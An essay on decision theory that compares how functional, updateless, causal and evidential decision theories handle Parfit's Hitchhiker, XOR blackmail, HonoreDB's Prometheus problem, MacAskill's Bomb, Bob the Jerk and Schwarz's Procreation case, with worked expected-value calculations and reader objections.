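Leong sets this out formally. He lists the facts that the problem fixes about the world, leaving out how the traveller makes decisions, which gives three incomplete, numbered descriptions. In description 1, she is in the desert at the start. In description 2, she is later in town, which requires the driver to have predicted "pay". In description 3, she is later still in the desert, which requires him to have predicted "don't pay". One procedure turns the traveller's observations into one of the three numbers, and her decision procedure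 turns that number into an act. If we give a refuser's decision procedure the number 2, it returns "don't pay". Description 2 can't be consistently completed with a refuser in it, but her procedure can still return an act because its input is only the number, which involves no contradiction.

The driver predicts what the refuser's procedure would output given the observations that a payer would make in town, which are consistent in the payer's case. He is infallible if he always gets this output right. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes prediction similarly, with the agent's decision function as an input to the predictor's. A function can be such an input even if nobody ever runs it in town.

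After rereading the description of updateless decision theory, Leong realised that it already did something very similar. But his post makes explicit that a policy has to cover some observations that the agent could not make without contradiction. Otherwise a refuser's policy would have no entry for being in town, and nothing would distinguish her from a payer.

 

Leong's solution settles what the driver predicts, but he notes that it gives little help with suppositions such as "what if the 1000th digit of pi were even?" We can give an agent the information that the digit is even and see what she does, but we don't learn from this what else would be true if it were. The solution also doesn't settle whether a traveller who has reached town should pay. A causal decision theorist can agree that her policy has an entry for the town, that the driver read it correctly and that this is why she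 is alive, and still see no reason to hand over $1,000 now.

### What the driver's model does

The driver might get his answer by simulating the traveller and showing the simulation a city street. Leong's later post, *Open Box Newcomb's Problem*, treats the transparent boxes in this way. Since an infallible predictor never shows a two-boxer a full box, we have to relax part of the description to compare the two acts. Leong thinks people usually do this by reading "the agent sees a full box" as "the agent sees a full box, or the predictor simulates her seeing one". He regards this as a social convention rather than a mathematical necessity. If we take the description literally, one-boxing is the only act consistent with it, so there is nothing to decide.

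A reader replied with a short computer program containing an agent and a predictor, in which two-boxing was a consistent outcome. Leong answered that the program might be correct, but that its author still had to justify treating it as the same problem. The program shows that a two-boxer whom the predictor tests on a full box is coherent, but it cannot show that this is the case the English description refers to.

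They also disagreed about whether the simulation is the agent. Leong thinks a predictor may need to copy only the parts of the agent's mind that make decisions. He compares the copy to a forged autograph, which is still a forgery even if it matches the real one atom for atom. Another reader objected that there is no sharp line between a person and a simulation of her, so a decision theory cannot have different rules for each. Soares argues in *Notes on "Can you control the past"* that the whole person, who has felt the wind on her face, is not in the predictor's past, but her procedure for deciding a simple problem may well be. He thinks this procedure controls what happens after each place where it runs.

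The disagreement matters because a sufficiently detailed model would give even a CDT agent a reason to pay. If she finds herself in town and cannot tell whether she is the traveller or the driver's simulation, paying may cause the driver to stop for the real traveller. She loses this reason if the driver uses a rough model with no experiences or works out her answer on paper. FDT's reason for paying still applies, because it requires only that his prediction depend on her decision function.

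### The termite letter

In Parfit's Hitchhiker, the wrong policy keeps the agent out of a situation she would like to be in. Soares and Fallenstein devised a problem, XOR blackmail, in which the agent's policy affects only the circumstances in which she receives a piece of news. The name comes from "exclusive or", the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two claims is true.

An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She doesn't know whether it is true. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty learns whether she has termites and drafts a letter asking for $1,000. The letter says he has sent it if and only if either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. He then predicts what she would do on receiving the letter, and sends it only if one of these conditions holds. The letter arrives, and she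 must decide whether to pay.

Suppose that the predictor is infallible. There are four combinations of letter and termites, and each policy makes two of them contradictory.

| Combination | If she would pay | If she would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Letter, termites | Contradictory | Loses $1,000,000 |
| No letter, termites | Loses $1,000,000 | Contradictory |
| Letter, no termites | Loses $1,000 | Contradictory |
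| No letter, no termites | Contradictory | Loses nothing |

Let *p* be the probability of termites before any letter comes. The expected losses are

$$L_{\text{pay}}=1{,}000{,}000\,p+1{,}000\,(1-p),\qquad L_{\text{refuse}}=1{,}000{,}000\,p$$

Refusing is better by 1,000 × (1 − *p*) dollars. If *p* is 0.1, a payer loses $100,900 on average and a refuser loses $100,000. A payer gets the letter only when her house is sound, and a refuser gets it only when hers is infested, but payers and refusers are equally likely to have termites.

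The EDT agent pays anyway. Given the letter, she calculates that if she pays, she certainly has no termites and loses $1,000, whereas if she refuses, she certainly has them and loses $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that perfect self-knowledge wouldn't help her, since she pays even if she already knows she will. Any competent predictor can therefore get money from her by sending good news at the right moments.

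CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose each has termites, receives the letter and refuses. The CDT agent thinks that if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and had termites, and would have lost another $1,000. This implies that an infallible predictor would have made a mistake. The FDT agent thinks that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and not sent the letter, though she would still have had termites.

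In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the FDT agent calculates that paying when she has termites would cost her $1,001,000. That sum includes both the infestation and the payment, so it can arise only if the predictor sends a letter by mistake. With an infallible predictor, the figure should be $1,000,000, as in the table. Refusing is better on either calculation.

### Choosing by making outcomes contradictory

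Soares defended this reasoning in an exchange with an anonymous acquaintance, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2017 as *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*. The title states his view of choice. A deterministic agent in a deterministic world will do only one of the things she considers, so every other option contradicts a full enough description of her and the world. If we write a program that lists the possible acts, works out their results and returns the best one, we make it contradictory for the program to return a worse one. Soares says the same of ordinary software, which we write so that the only consistent way for electricity to flow through the computer is the one that does our tax returns.

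He illustrates this with a problem that has no predictor. An agent can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she needs a hospital check costing $1,000. We tell her that she takes the $100 if and only if a ray has struck her. An EDT agent believes us, concludes that taking the $100 would mean a net loss of $900, and takes the $1, so what we told her stays true. A CDT agent takes the $100 and proves us wrong. So whether the description is consistent depends on how the agent makes decisions, and an agent is better off if her decisions contradict an unfavorable description.

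This example doesn't rely on FDT, since a CDT agent makes the description false too. But being able to make outcomes contradictory isn't enough for an agent to know which ones to choose. In the termite problem, a payer makes it contradictory to have both the letter and termites, which is the outcome she fears when she opens the envelope. She overlooks that paying also rules out having neither, and that any termites would now come without a letter. One has to compare whole columns of the table to see this.

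Soares therefore has the agent respond to the letter by reasoning as though she were not yet sure whether her situation is consistent, rather than from the fact that she is holding the letter. If she has the letter and no termites, her refusal makes that situation contradictory, so it never existed.

Soares argues that a policy of refusing can help even though nobody is ever in a contradictory situation, because the predictor has to consider situations before he knows which of them are consistent. The predictor imagines the agent with a sound house and the letter, sees that she would refuse, and so cannot send it. A refuser who is really holding the letter has termites, and refusing doesn't remove them. As Soares puts it, "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". Levinstein compares this to game theory, where players work out what they would do at a late stage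 that rational players would never reach.

This is Leong's idea of a response to an impossible input. The response matters here because the predictor reads the refuser's entry for "letter, no termites" and acts on it, although she never uses that entry.

### The correspondent's objections

The acquaintance suspected that many decision problems involving perfect predictors are self-contradictory, in which case it wouldn't matter what any theory recommends. A reader commenting under *Decision Theory FAQ* makes a similar complaint about Newcomb's problem. The reader argues that a perfect prediction and a free choice made after it are either inconsistent or need some further assumption, such as causes that work backwards in time.

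Soares gave two replies. The first was that the termite problem still works if the predictor is right only 99% of the time, and probably even at 51% if termites cost enough compared with the payment. To check the lower figure, suppose termites are as likely as not. Someone holding the letter then has a 49% chance of termites if she pays and a 51% chance if she refuses. An EDT agent values this difference at 2% of $1,000,000, or $20,000, so she still pays the $1,000. All four combinations can now occur, and the theories still disagree. This reply doesn't rely on FDT, and it is enough to answer the charge that the problem is contradictory.

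He also replied that every decision problem has inconsistent branches. That claim assumes determinism, which a causal decision theorist can accept. But it shows only that reasoning about impossibilities is not a fault in itself. Soares says the real question is which impossibilities an agent should imagine, and his answer is FDT.

The acquaintance also worried that paying seems best once the letter arrives, even if never paying may be the best strategy at the start. An agent who has the letter and pays must be in the world without termites, since otherwise there would be a contradiction. Soares disagreed, because paying has no effect on termites and so always wastes $1,000. A CDT agent would accept this argument, and only someone who accepts EDT's way of supposing would object. For the same reason, the termite letter cannot show that an agent should ignore the letter's arrival, since a CDT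 agent takes full account of it and still refuses to pay.

A second blackmail problem does separate the two theories. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if published. She can start a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000, and she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. CDT and EDT agents who receive her demand pay, because $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. The FDT agent refuses, reasoning that the blackmailer would not have started the program if the agent were going to refuse. If the blackmailer is infallible, an agent who would refuse to pay never receives the demand, just as such an agent never reaches town in Parfit's Hitchhiker.

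Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers. A payer always loses $1,000, and a refuser loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, so the FDT agent still refuses. She refuses even after she receives the demand and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake about her. She then loses $1,000,000 by following a policy that saves $100 on average. Because the blackmailer can make mistakes, refusing doesn't make the situation contradictory, and her refusal depends entirely on the claim that she should choose by the probabilities she held before the demand arrived.

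The acquaintance's last objection was to this claim. FDT may be best in advance, the acquaintance argued, but someone who cares about her own life from now on, and not about other instances of her decision procedure, should do whatever is best given what she has learned. Soares answered that anyone who can commit herself to future behaviour has good reason to commit to FDT for all problems that begin in her future. A CDT agent can accept that, but she will not extend the commitment to problems that have already begun, and Soares argued that this leaves her open to exploitation.

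Soares describes a wealthy AI system and a researcher who has a copy of its original source code. The researcher can release a virus that would cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays $100 million to stop it. He releases it only if he is confident that the system will pay. The system has a chance to change its own code after he has taken the copy but before he decides. A system that follows CDT pays, even though it could have committed itself to refusing, while one that follows FDT refuses. Soares presents this as an intuitive reason to prefer FDT, but concedes that it would not persuade a true CDT agent. He says that CDT is internally consistent and that no argument would make such an agent want to use another theory for problems that began in its past.

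## Prometheus, who creates only those he expects to take one box

The traveller in the desert and the victim of blackmail exist whatever their policies are, so a policy can be better or worse for them. In the LessWrong post *You're in Newcomb's Box*, HonoreDB (2011) described a problem in which an agent with the wrong policy would probably never exist, so there would be nobody for that policy to be worse for.

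### Two boxes of $100

Omega, a wise and trustworthy being, shows the agent two boxes with $100 in each. She can take both or only Box B, and her choice has no other consequences. Before she chooses, Omega tells her that a god called Prometheus created her. Prometheus had a large set of blueprints for possible human embryos. Whenever he guessed that a blueprint would grow into someone who would take only Box B in this situation, he made the embryo and implanted it in a woman. He filed the other blueprints away. His guesses were very good but not perfect.

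In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers usually end up with more money, but here they end up with less, because each box contains $100 whatever Prometheus guessed. The only advantage of being a one-boxer is a better chance of existing.

Let *q* be the probability that Prometheus judges a blueprint correctly, and suppose it is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. Let *V* be how much the agent values existing, in dollars, and give never existing a value of 0. The expected values are then

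$$U_{\text{one}}=q\,(V+100),\qquad U_{\text{both}}=(1-q)\,(V+200)$$

If *q* is 0.9 and *V* is 1,000, taking one box has an expected value of 0.9 × 1,100 = 990, and taking both has an expected value of 0.1 × 1,200 = 120. Both figures account for the possibility that Prometheus never creates the agent. An agent who updates on her existence rules that possibility out. She then has *V* whatever she does, so she only compares $100 with $200.

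Taking one box is still the better policy when *V* is well below 1,000. Even if *V* is 0, it scores 90 and taking both scores 20, because an agent who doesn't exist can't collect any money. With *q* at 0.9, taking both is better only if *V* is below −87.50. The agent's life is then bad enough that, on this formula, she does better with a policy that makes Prometheus unlikely to create her.

CDT and EDT agents take both boxes. The CDT agent sees that nothing she does now can affect what Prometheus did before her birth. The EDT agent already knows that she exists, so by taking both she would learn only that Prometheus made a mistake, which doesn't reduce her payoff. Before she deliberates, she may well expect to take one box, because if half the blueprints were for one-boxers, nine out of ten living people are one-boxers. But that expectation gives her no reason to leave $100 behind.

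The UDT agent takes one box if her prior probabilities include the uncreated branch and she values it at 0. The FDT agent does the same if Prometheus's guess also depends on her decision function. HonoreDB doesn't explain how Prometheus reads a blueprint. If he works through the reasoning she would do as an adult, this further condition holds. If he looks for a gene that one-boxers tend to have, the gene is like the lesion in the smoking problem, and the FDT agent takes both boxes.

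The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) finds this sensitivity to method absurd. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* describes a genetic test and a simulation that always give the same predictions, including the same mistakes. An FDT agent would still take both boxes if the predictor used the test and only one if he ran the simulation. FDT's defenders can reply that if the agent's decision function had returned something else, the simulation's result would have changed and her gene would not have. But that claim is a counterpossible of a kind they have no theory for.

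In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill doubts that there is a clear line between machines that compute the same function and machines that don't. He describes a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign wherever ours has none and leaves it out wherever ours has one. The two calculators compute the same function if the sign means "positive" there, but different functions if it means "negative", as it does here. He thinks the physical facts don't settle which description is right. A blueprint is even harder to classify, because it doesn't compute anything until somebody builds it.

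For the rest of the section, suppose that Prometheus does work through the agent's reasoning. The theories still disagree, but now about whether she should update on her existence.

### Already past the filter

Many of HonoreDB's readers thought the answer was obviously to take both boxes. One pointed out that embryos can't think, so anyone able to consider the problem has already passed Prometheus's filter. If that person takes both boxes, Prometheus's prediction was wrong, but the person still exists, and nobody in the story will punish them.

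A favourite argument for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem is to ask two-boxers why they aren't rich. A commenter called ArisKatsaris turned this argument against one-boxers in the Prometheus problem. There are fewer two-boxers here, but ArisKatsaris observed that those who exist have $200 each, while the one-boxers who exist have $100.

Those who favored one-boxing answered that this reasoning also leads people to take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, and that people who follow it hardly ever see the million. A reader named wedifrid argued that Prometheus gives out life just as the predictor gives out the million, so anyone who leaves the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem should also leave the $100 in Prometheus's game.

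I think the analogy shows that "I already exist" can't be the whole argument for someone who takes only one box when the boxes are transparent. She needs to explain why a fact about her existence should count when a fact about the box shouldn't. She might point to two differences.

One difference is that the losers in the transparent boxes problem exist and face an empty box, while Prometheus's losers are never created. Suppose he has 1,000 blueprints for one-boxers and 1,000 for two-boxers, and predicts correctly 90% of the time for each group. He creates 900 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers. If *V*, the value of existing, is 1,000, the living one-boxers average 1,100 each and the living two-boxers 1,200. Averaged over all the blueprints of each type, the figures are 990 and 120. Nobody disputes either calculation, but defenders of one-boxing have to persuade a living person that she should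 care about the average over blueprints.

The other difference is that the agent in Prometheus's problem could not have promised anything before he made his decision, because she did not yet exist. The traveller in Parfit's Hitchhiker has at least some reason to pay, because she would gladly have bound herself to it in the desert. A defender can still say, as one reader did, that Prometheus's agent would have committed herself if she had been able to. But this replaces a real earlier self, whose interests the later agent shares, with an imaginary one.

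Another commenter thought it dangerous in general to update on one's existence, because no counterpart can ever update on not existing. With ordinary evidence, such as a patient's test result, a person can observe either outcome, and her beliefs can be right on average over both. Here, nobody can ever observe that she doesn't exist. The resulting belief still isn't mistaken, because everyone who concludes that Prometheus expected her to take one box is correct. The commenter still needs to explain why the agent should go on caring about the branch she has correctly ruled out.

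It is unclear what UDT implies here. One reader took it to mean that he should do what is best for all his copies, in every possible world, that face the same decision. Copies Prometheus never made don't face it, so the existing copies should each take $200. He then noticed a possible flaw in this reasoning. Prometheus bases his decision on what the copies do, so their choice affects how many of them exist. Holding the population fixed while varying the policy ignores this effect.

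UDT also counts courses of events in which the agent never gets to use her policy, so the branch in which Prometheus doesn't create her stays in the expected-utility sum unless the theory makes a special exception for it. Someone else suggested that even a UDT agent can take her existence for granted, since anybody making a decision must exist. This is partly right, because nobody observes her own nonexistence, so the agent's policy needs no entry for the uncreated branch, whereas it does need one for an empty transparent box.

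### Mutilation, a leg and a bomb

Taking one box is easy when only $100 is at stake. ArisKatsaris asked whether one-boxers would still do as Prometheus expected if he created only people he expected to choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars.

Suppose existing is worth $10 million to the agent, the mutilation would be as bad as losing $4 million, and Prometheus is right 99.99% of the time. The policy of mutilating herself has an expected value of 0.9999 × $6,000,000 = $5,999,400, and the policy of taking the million has an expected value of 0.0001 × $11,000,000 = $1,100. Under a policy-level theory that counts never existing as 0, she should therefore mutilate herself. If she updates on her existence, she is choosing between losing $4 million and gaining $1 million.

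ArisKatsaris would take the money. He accepted that there might be ten thousand people who chose mutilation for each person like him, but replied, "I already know I'm like me, and I'm the one I'm concerned about." This reply works for someone who already knows what he will do, but an undecided agent can't appeal to the kind of person she is, because she is still trying to settle that. She has to rely on the simpler thought that she exists either way.

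Some readers objected that not existing is better than obeying a sufficiently horrible demand. That is true only if the mutilation would leave her life worth almost nothing (less than about $1,100 in this example). Another suggestion was that people should refuse collectively, to deter creators from making such demands. This might work on a creator who based his demand on what people would tolerate, but Prometheus's demand is fixed, so refusing would only mean that more blueprints end up in the file.

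HonoreDB admitted that these cases might have made a better trap than the one in the post, which treated evolution as the creator. HonoreDB had written the post as a challenge for readers to refute. In ArisKatsaris's more everyday version, a mother has a child because she is 99.9% certain that he will support the Boston Celtics. Must he support them, even if he comes to hate both her and the team? An FDT agent can usually say no, because the mother's confidence comes from her hopes and her plans for his upbringing, not from working through his adult reasoning. This reply is awkward because it excuses him on the grounds that his mother is a poor predictor, whereas most people would say that her prediction doesn't matter.

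Bentham's Bulldog describes a similar case in which a predictor wakes people instead of creating them. Everyone in the world is in a deep sleep. The predictor simulates each sleeper to see whether she would, thirty years after waking, painfully cut off her own leg for no benefit. He is right 99.9% of the time, and he wakes only the people he expects to do it. Waking is very good for them. If waking adds *W* to a person's utility and losing the leg subtracts *L*, the policy of cutting has an expected utility of 0.999 × (*W* − *L*), and the policy of keeping the leg has an expected utility of 0.001 × *W*. Cutting is therefore the better policy if *W* is more than about 1.001 × *L*.

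Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be crazy to cut off one's leg after thirty years awake. I find this the cleaner test because a sleeper exists and has interests, so nobody can blame the result on a doubtful assumption about the value of never existing. If the FDT agent's choice seems wrong here too, the mistake is its refusal to update.

MacAskill's Bomb goes further, since the agent loses her life to save $100. She must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago, and whose failure rate was one in a trillion trillion, simulated the agent. She put a bomb in Left if she expected the agent to take Right, and otherwise kept Left empty. She left a note saying that she expected the agent to take Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never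 face another predictor.

CDT and EDT agents take Right and pay the $100, while the FDT agent takes Left. By the probabilities she held at the start, taking Left does her no harm unless the predictor makes a mistake, whereas taking Right always costs $100. Right would be the better policy only if she valued her life at more than $100 trillion trillion. She therefore sets off the bomb even though she can see it, because agents with her policy almost never find themselves in that situation.

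MacAskill says that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring her should choose the act that brings her most. Taking one of Prometheus's boxes also violates it, since she is certain to get $100 when she could have had $200. But paying the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker violates it too, and many people think paying is right. Anyone who would pay has to reject the principle or find an exception to it.

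A reader of MacAskill's essay asked what the simulated agent sees when the predictor runs its simulation. If she sees the bomb and the note, the agent's response to them affects the prediction, and MacAskill's objection to FDT works. If she sees two closed boxes, the agent's response to a visible bomb has no influence on whether there is one. An FDT agent could then take Left when the boxes are closed and Right when she sees a bomb, and she would survive. But MacAskill can easily stipulate that the simulated agent sees the bomb, so the ambiguity doesn't defeat his objection.

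Some of FDT's defenders think its critics have misunderstood the setting. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) treats one-boxing in Newcomb's problem as a consequence of subjunctive dependence. A critic can accept this dependence and still ask how it helps someone who is looking at the bomb.

Bomb and Prometheus's problem also differ in who loses by the policy. In Bomb, an agent who takes Left suffers only when the predictor has made an extremely rare mistake. In Prometheus's problem, every one-boxer he creates gives up $100, including those he judged correctly. On the policy-level view, each of them got her life in exchange. The victim in Bomb gets nothing, and the policy's benefits occur only in courses of events that didn't happen.

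### Acts, characters and rules

Academic critics of policy selection have other arguments besides gruesome examples. MacAskill thinks that FDT's defenders confuse the question of which act is right with the question of which way of making decisions is best to have. A chess player wins by checkmating her opponent, but she would play badly if she thought only about checkmate. She does better with rules such as keeping her queen back early in the game, which help her win but don't change what counts as winning.

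He therefore proposes applying CDT separately to everything, including acts and character, which he calls global CDT. In Prometheus's problem, taking both boxes is the best act because it causes the agent to get another $100. A one-boxer's character is the best character because a blueprint for an agent who has it causes Prometheus to build her. On this view, it is consistent to say that a one-boxer has the most useful character and that it causes her to act irrationally when she faces the boxes.

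I'm not sure a defender of FDT loses much by accepting this. She can still tell an engineer to build one-boxers and admit that academics use the word "rational" for something else. But she can no longer tell an agent who already exists that taking both boxes is a mistake, which is the advice the agent wanted.

Schwarz adds that an agent's success depends on her surroundings as well as her policy. An engineer might want to build an FDT agent for a world full of blackmailers, but not for one in which somebody punishes FDT agents by offering them worse choices. Schwarz also suggests changing what the agent cares about. Somebody with a strong sense of pride may prefer ruin to giving in to blackmail, so she would refuse even if she followed CDT. Similarly, a creature who disliked taking Box A would meet Prometheus's requirement. She would leave the box behind without considering the possibility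 of never having been created, so he would create her.

One objection in MacAskill's essay seems to me to fail. Suppose an agent used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. MacAskill argues that if she chooses by her earlier probabilities, she must eat avocado. The researcher Abram Demski replied in the comments on the essay that "eat whichever I turn out to like" is also a policy, and that by her earlier probabilities it is better than eating avocado regardless. An updateless agent differs from other agents only when her response to the evidence affects whether she receives that evidence.

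Demski says that anyone who describes a decision problem, including a strange one like Bomb, should explain how agents come to be in it. He calls this explanation the construction, and judges a policy by how well it does over the whole construction. In Bomb, the construction includes the predictor's trillion trillion chances to be right, so he thinks we may count them. For Prometheus, the construction is the file of blueprints. But it begins before the agent exists, so a critic can ask why the agent should reason from that starting point.

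In the Oxford thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett tries to keep the causal part of CDT while evaluating policies. The resulting theory doesn't allow the agent to condition on observations she makes at certain times. Barnett concedes that this restriction is counterintuitive, but argues that a theory needs it if predictions and simulations are to matter, and that it becomes a virtue when the agent has to give reliable assurances. This defence works less well for Prometheus's creature, because Prometheus, unlike the driver in the desert, never asks for an assurance, and she never gives one. Barnett also considers where in time a policy is located. In Prometheus's problem, it would have to be in the blueprint, before the agent has had any thoughts.

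### What the zero stands for

The policy of taking one box came out ahead, 990 to 120, because we assigned a value of 0 to the branch where the agent is never created. HonoreDB noted that not everyone would accept that value. Some people would hate to stop existing but wouldn't mind never having existed. HonoreDB prefers a universe that includes HonoreDB, and suspects that most of us feel the same about ourselves.

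The 0 can't be the value of an act's outcome, because the agent never acts in the uncreated branch. Schwarz noticed a similar difficulty in blackmail cases, where FDT judges an act by looking at situations in which nobody performs it. He recommends that FDT's defenders consider what would happen if the agent's decision function returned the act, rather than what would happen if she did it. The outcome is then a whole course of events, which may or may not include her. A utility function can assign a value to that course of events, but the value doesn't have to be 0.

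An impartial agent cares about how well things go and has no special interest in herself. Suppose that if Prometheus rejects her blueprint, he uses another to make a one-boxer, who lives just as well and collects $100. The outcome in which she isn't created is then worth 1,100. Her policy of taking one box is worth 1,100 whether or not he creates her, and her policy of taking both is worth 0.1 × 1,200 + 0.9 × 1,100 = 1,110, so she should take both. Somebody will exist in either case, and taking both adds a chance that this person has another $100.

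A commenter claimed that total utilitarians should take one box and average utilitarians should take both. A total utilitarian adds up everyone's well-being, so if nobody replaces the agent, the original figures of 990 for one box and 120 for both still apply. For an average utilitarian, adding a person raises the average only if she is better off than the people already there are on average, so their average replaces 0 as the value of the agent not existing. With our figures, the average utilitarian takes both boxes if other people average more than 1,087.50, and one box if they average less. The commenter was therefore right about average utilitarians only if other people are doing about as well as the agent, or better.

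An agent can be selfish in two ways. She may want the world to contain her, living well, which is a preference about what the world is like, and a world without her ranks low by it. Or she may care about how things go for her from her own point of view. To apply that preference, we need both a world and a particular person in it whose life we assess. If Prometheus doesn't create her, there is no such person, so the value of that outcome is undefined rather than zero, just as the height of the tallest tree is undefined in a garden with no trees.

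Believing in many worlds doesn't settle the question either. One reader suggested that an agent who takes both boxes exists in this universe but in far fewer of the others. Another replied that he didn't care about existing in fewer universes, because copies elsewhere added nothing to his own life and he only wanted to know how that life would go.

### Can existing be better for someone?

Philosophers have argued about this outside decision theory, in asking whether parents benefit a child by having her. John Broome thinks that existing can't be better for a person than never existing. If it were, he argues, then never existing would have been worse for her, but if she had never existed, there would have been no one for it to be worse for. His argument still allows that her life can be good for her.

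Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz reject the step from "better" to "would have been worse". In their view, "better for" is a relation between a person and two states of affairs, and it can hold only if the person exists. Since she does exist, her existence can be better for her than her non-existence. But if she hadn't existed, the relation wouldn't have held, so non-existence wouldn't have been worse for her. To explain what makes the comparison true, they imagine a guardian angel who cares about her for her own sake. If her life is good, the angel should prefer that she exists.

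Their answer suits the agent in front of the boxes quite well, because they think the question has an answer if she exists, and she does when she asks it. Their view also implies that the comparison would not hold if she had never existed, which is stranger, and people who find that intolerable will side with Broome. One of HonoreDB's readers offered a small piece of evidence for Broome's side when he said he didn't feel that he was thwarting his potential children by failing to have as many as possible. Perhaps he should feel that way if each of them is missing out on something worth *V*.

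Suppose Broome is right and the agent cares only about what is better for her. The uncreated branch then has no value, not even zero. Both policies give that branch some probability, so we can't calculate the expected value of either. We could proceed in several ways.

| Treatment of the uncreated branch | Take one box | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| Value of 0 | 990 | 120 |
| A one-boxer replaces her | 1,100 | 1,110 |
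| No value, and we leave it out and average over the rest | 1,100 | 1,200 |
| No value, and we keep it in the sum | Undefined | Undefined |

If we delete the missing terms, we get 990 and 120 again, because deleting them from the sum is the same as counting them as 0. To leave the branch out properly, we have to average over the remaining branches, which gives 1,100 and 1,200, the same figures as for an agent who has updated on her existence. So a policy-level theory can recommend taking both boxes without updating on anything, because the agent's values assign no number, not even 0, to the branch that updating would have removed.

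The last row is worse for the theory because it yields no recommendation in any problem where one of the policies might prevent the agent from existing. We could try different numbers for the missing value and see whether the same policy is best for all of them. With *q* at 0.9 and *V* at 1,000, taking one box is better for every number below 1,087.50, and taking both is better for every number above it. But if the comparison really is undefined, we have no grounds for preferring the lower numbers.

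Broome's argument doesn't show that one-boxing is a mistake for everybody. Decision theory works with an agent's preferences, and she may prefer a world that contains her even if existing isn't better *for her*, just as someone may want a language to survive without thinking that survival benefits the language. HonoreDB's higher score for the universe seems to be a preference of this sort, and it gives an agent who shares it a reason to take one box. An agent who only wants her own life to go well lacks that reason, and I suspect more of us are like her than HonoreDB supposed.

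### Bob the Jerk

In 2012, another LessWrong user asked whether an agent should create Bob the Jerk. Omega gives the agent the means to create Bob, who would make her life worse. Bob has done nothing for her, but in another possible world he exists, she doesn't, and he has the chance to create her. He creates her only if he concludes that she would create him.

Let her life be worth *Y* without Bob and *Y* − *X* with him, and let never existing be worth 0. Of the worlds that start with one of them and not the other, let *p* be the share of prior probability that belongs to Bob's. If her policy is to create him, she exists in all these worlds and has *Y* − *X* in each. If she refuses, she has *Y* in her own worlds and 0 in his, an average of (1 − *p*)*Y*. Creating him is therefore better when

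$$X<p\,Y$$

If his worlds are as probable as hers, she should create him as long as he reduces the value of her life by less than half. If there are a thousand worlds like hers for every one like his, she should create him only if he reduces it by less than a thousandth. An agent who assigns no value to branches where she doesn't exist, and averages over the others, never creates him.

So almost everything depends on *p*, and readers disagreed about how to find it. One argued that it must be tiny. A common proposal gives a possibility less prior probability the longer its shortest complete description is, and a description of Bob has to include a description of her, because he must work out what she would do. Another replied that she has to model Bob to understand the bargain, so the same reasoning applies in reverse. Many slightly different people could also play Bob's part, so perhaps she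 should add up all their probabilities.

It is no harder to invent an Anti-Bob, who would create the agent only if she refused to create Bob, or would create her and torture her forever if she agreed to create Bob. If she considers every possible creator who might care about her policy, she will find some who reward each thing she could do and others who punish it, and she has no obvious way to show that the rewards and punishments cancel out.

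Prometheus doesn't cause this trouble, because Omega is trustworthy and says that Prometheus existed, had the blueprints and followed the rule. That history gives a probability to the branch in which the agent is never created. But Omega giving her a way to make Bob is no evidence that a world which started with Bob was ever likely. Demski's demand for a construction would exclude Bob until somebody described a process that sometimes produces his world and sometimes hers, such as a coin toss that decides which of them Omega makes first. With a fair coin, *p* is one half, and a UDT agent who values never existing at 0 creates Bob if he reduces the value of her life by less than half. Without such a process, she needs a prior over possible creators to calculate what her policy is worth, and UDT doesn't supply one.

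## A father with the same decision function, and evolution as creator

Prometheus decided whether to create someone by reading her blueprint, which no real creator does. Parents rarely try to work out what their child will decide thirty years later, but a parent may once have faced the same decision as the child and reasoned about it in the same way. FDT treats the two decisions as linked, even though nobody predicted anything.

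### Procreation

Schwarz uses such a link against FDT in a case he calls Procreation. An agent is deciding whether to have a child, which she knows would make her life miserable. She also has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. She would much rather exist miserably than not exist. If FDT recommended having no children, her father would probably have had none, and she would probably not exist. So FDT tells her to have the child.

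Suppose that existing is worth 100 to her, that the misery of parenthood takes away 40, and that never existing counts as 0. Let *p* be the probability that her father ran the same decision function on the same problem. If he didn't, he had her anyway. Then

$$U_{\text{child}}=60,\qquad U_{\text{refrain}}=100\,(1-p)$$

If her function returns "have the child", she exists whichever kind of father she had, but if it returns "refrain", she exists only if her father ran a different function. FDT therefore recommends having the child when *p* is more than 0.4. At *p* = 0.9, the expected value is 60 for having the child and 10 for refraining. An agent who updates on her existence compares 60 with 100 and refrains. CDT and EDT agents also refrain, because they take their own birth as settled.

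Schwarz adds that the agent's existence slightly confirms that her father followed FDT, since she knows he decided to have her. In the version above it doesn't, because he would have had her either way. But if a father who decides in some other way has a child only half the time, the cutoff for *p* falls to 0.25. An agent who starts with *p* at 0.25 should raise it to 0.4 when she learns that she exists, so the cutoff for her current probability is still 0.4.

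### Do FDT agents live worse lives?

Schwarz concludes that in Procreation "FDT agents have a much worse life than CDT agents". Procreation is meant to be worse for FDT than the blackmail cases, where an FDT agent's own disposition keeps blackmailers away. The daughter benefits from her father's willingness to have children but never from her own, and she goes through the misery of having them because she and her father share a decision function.

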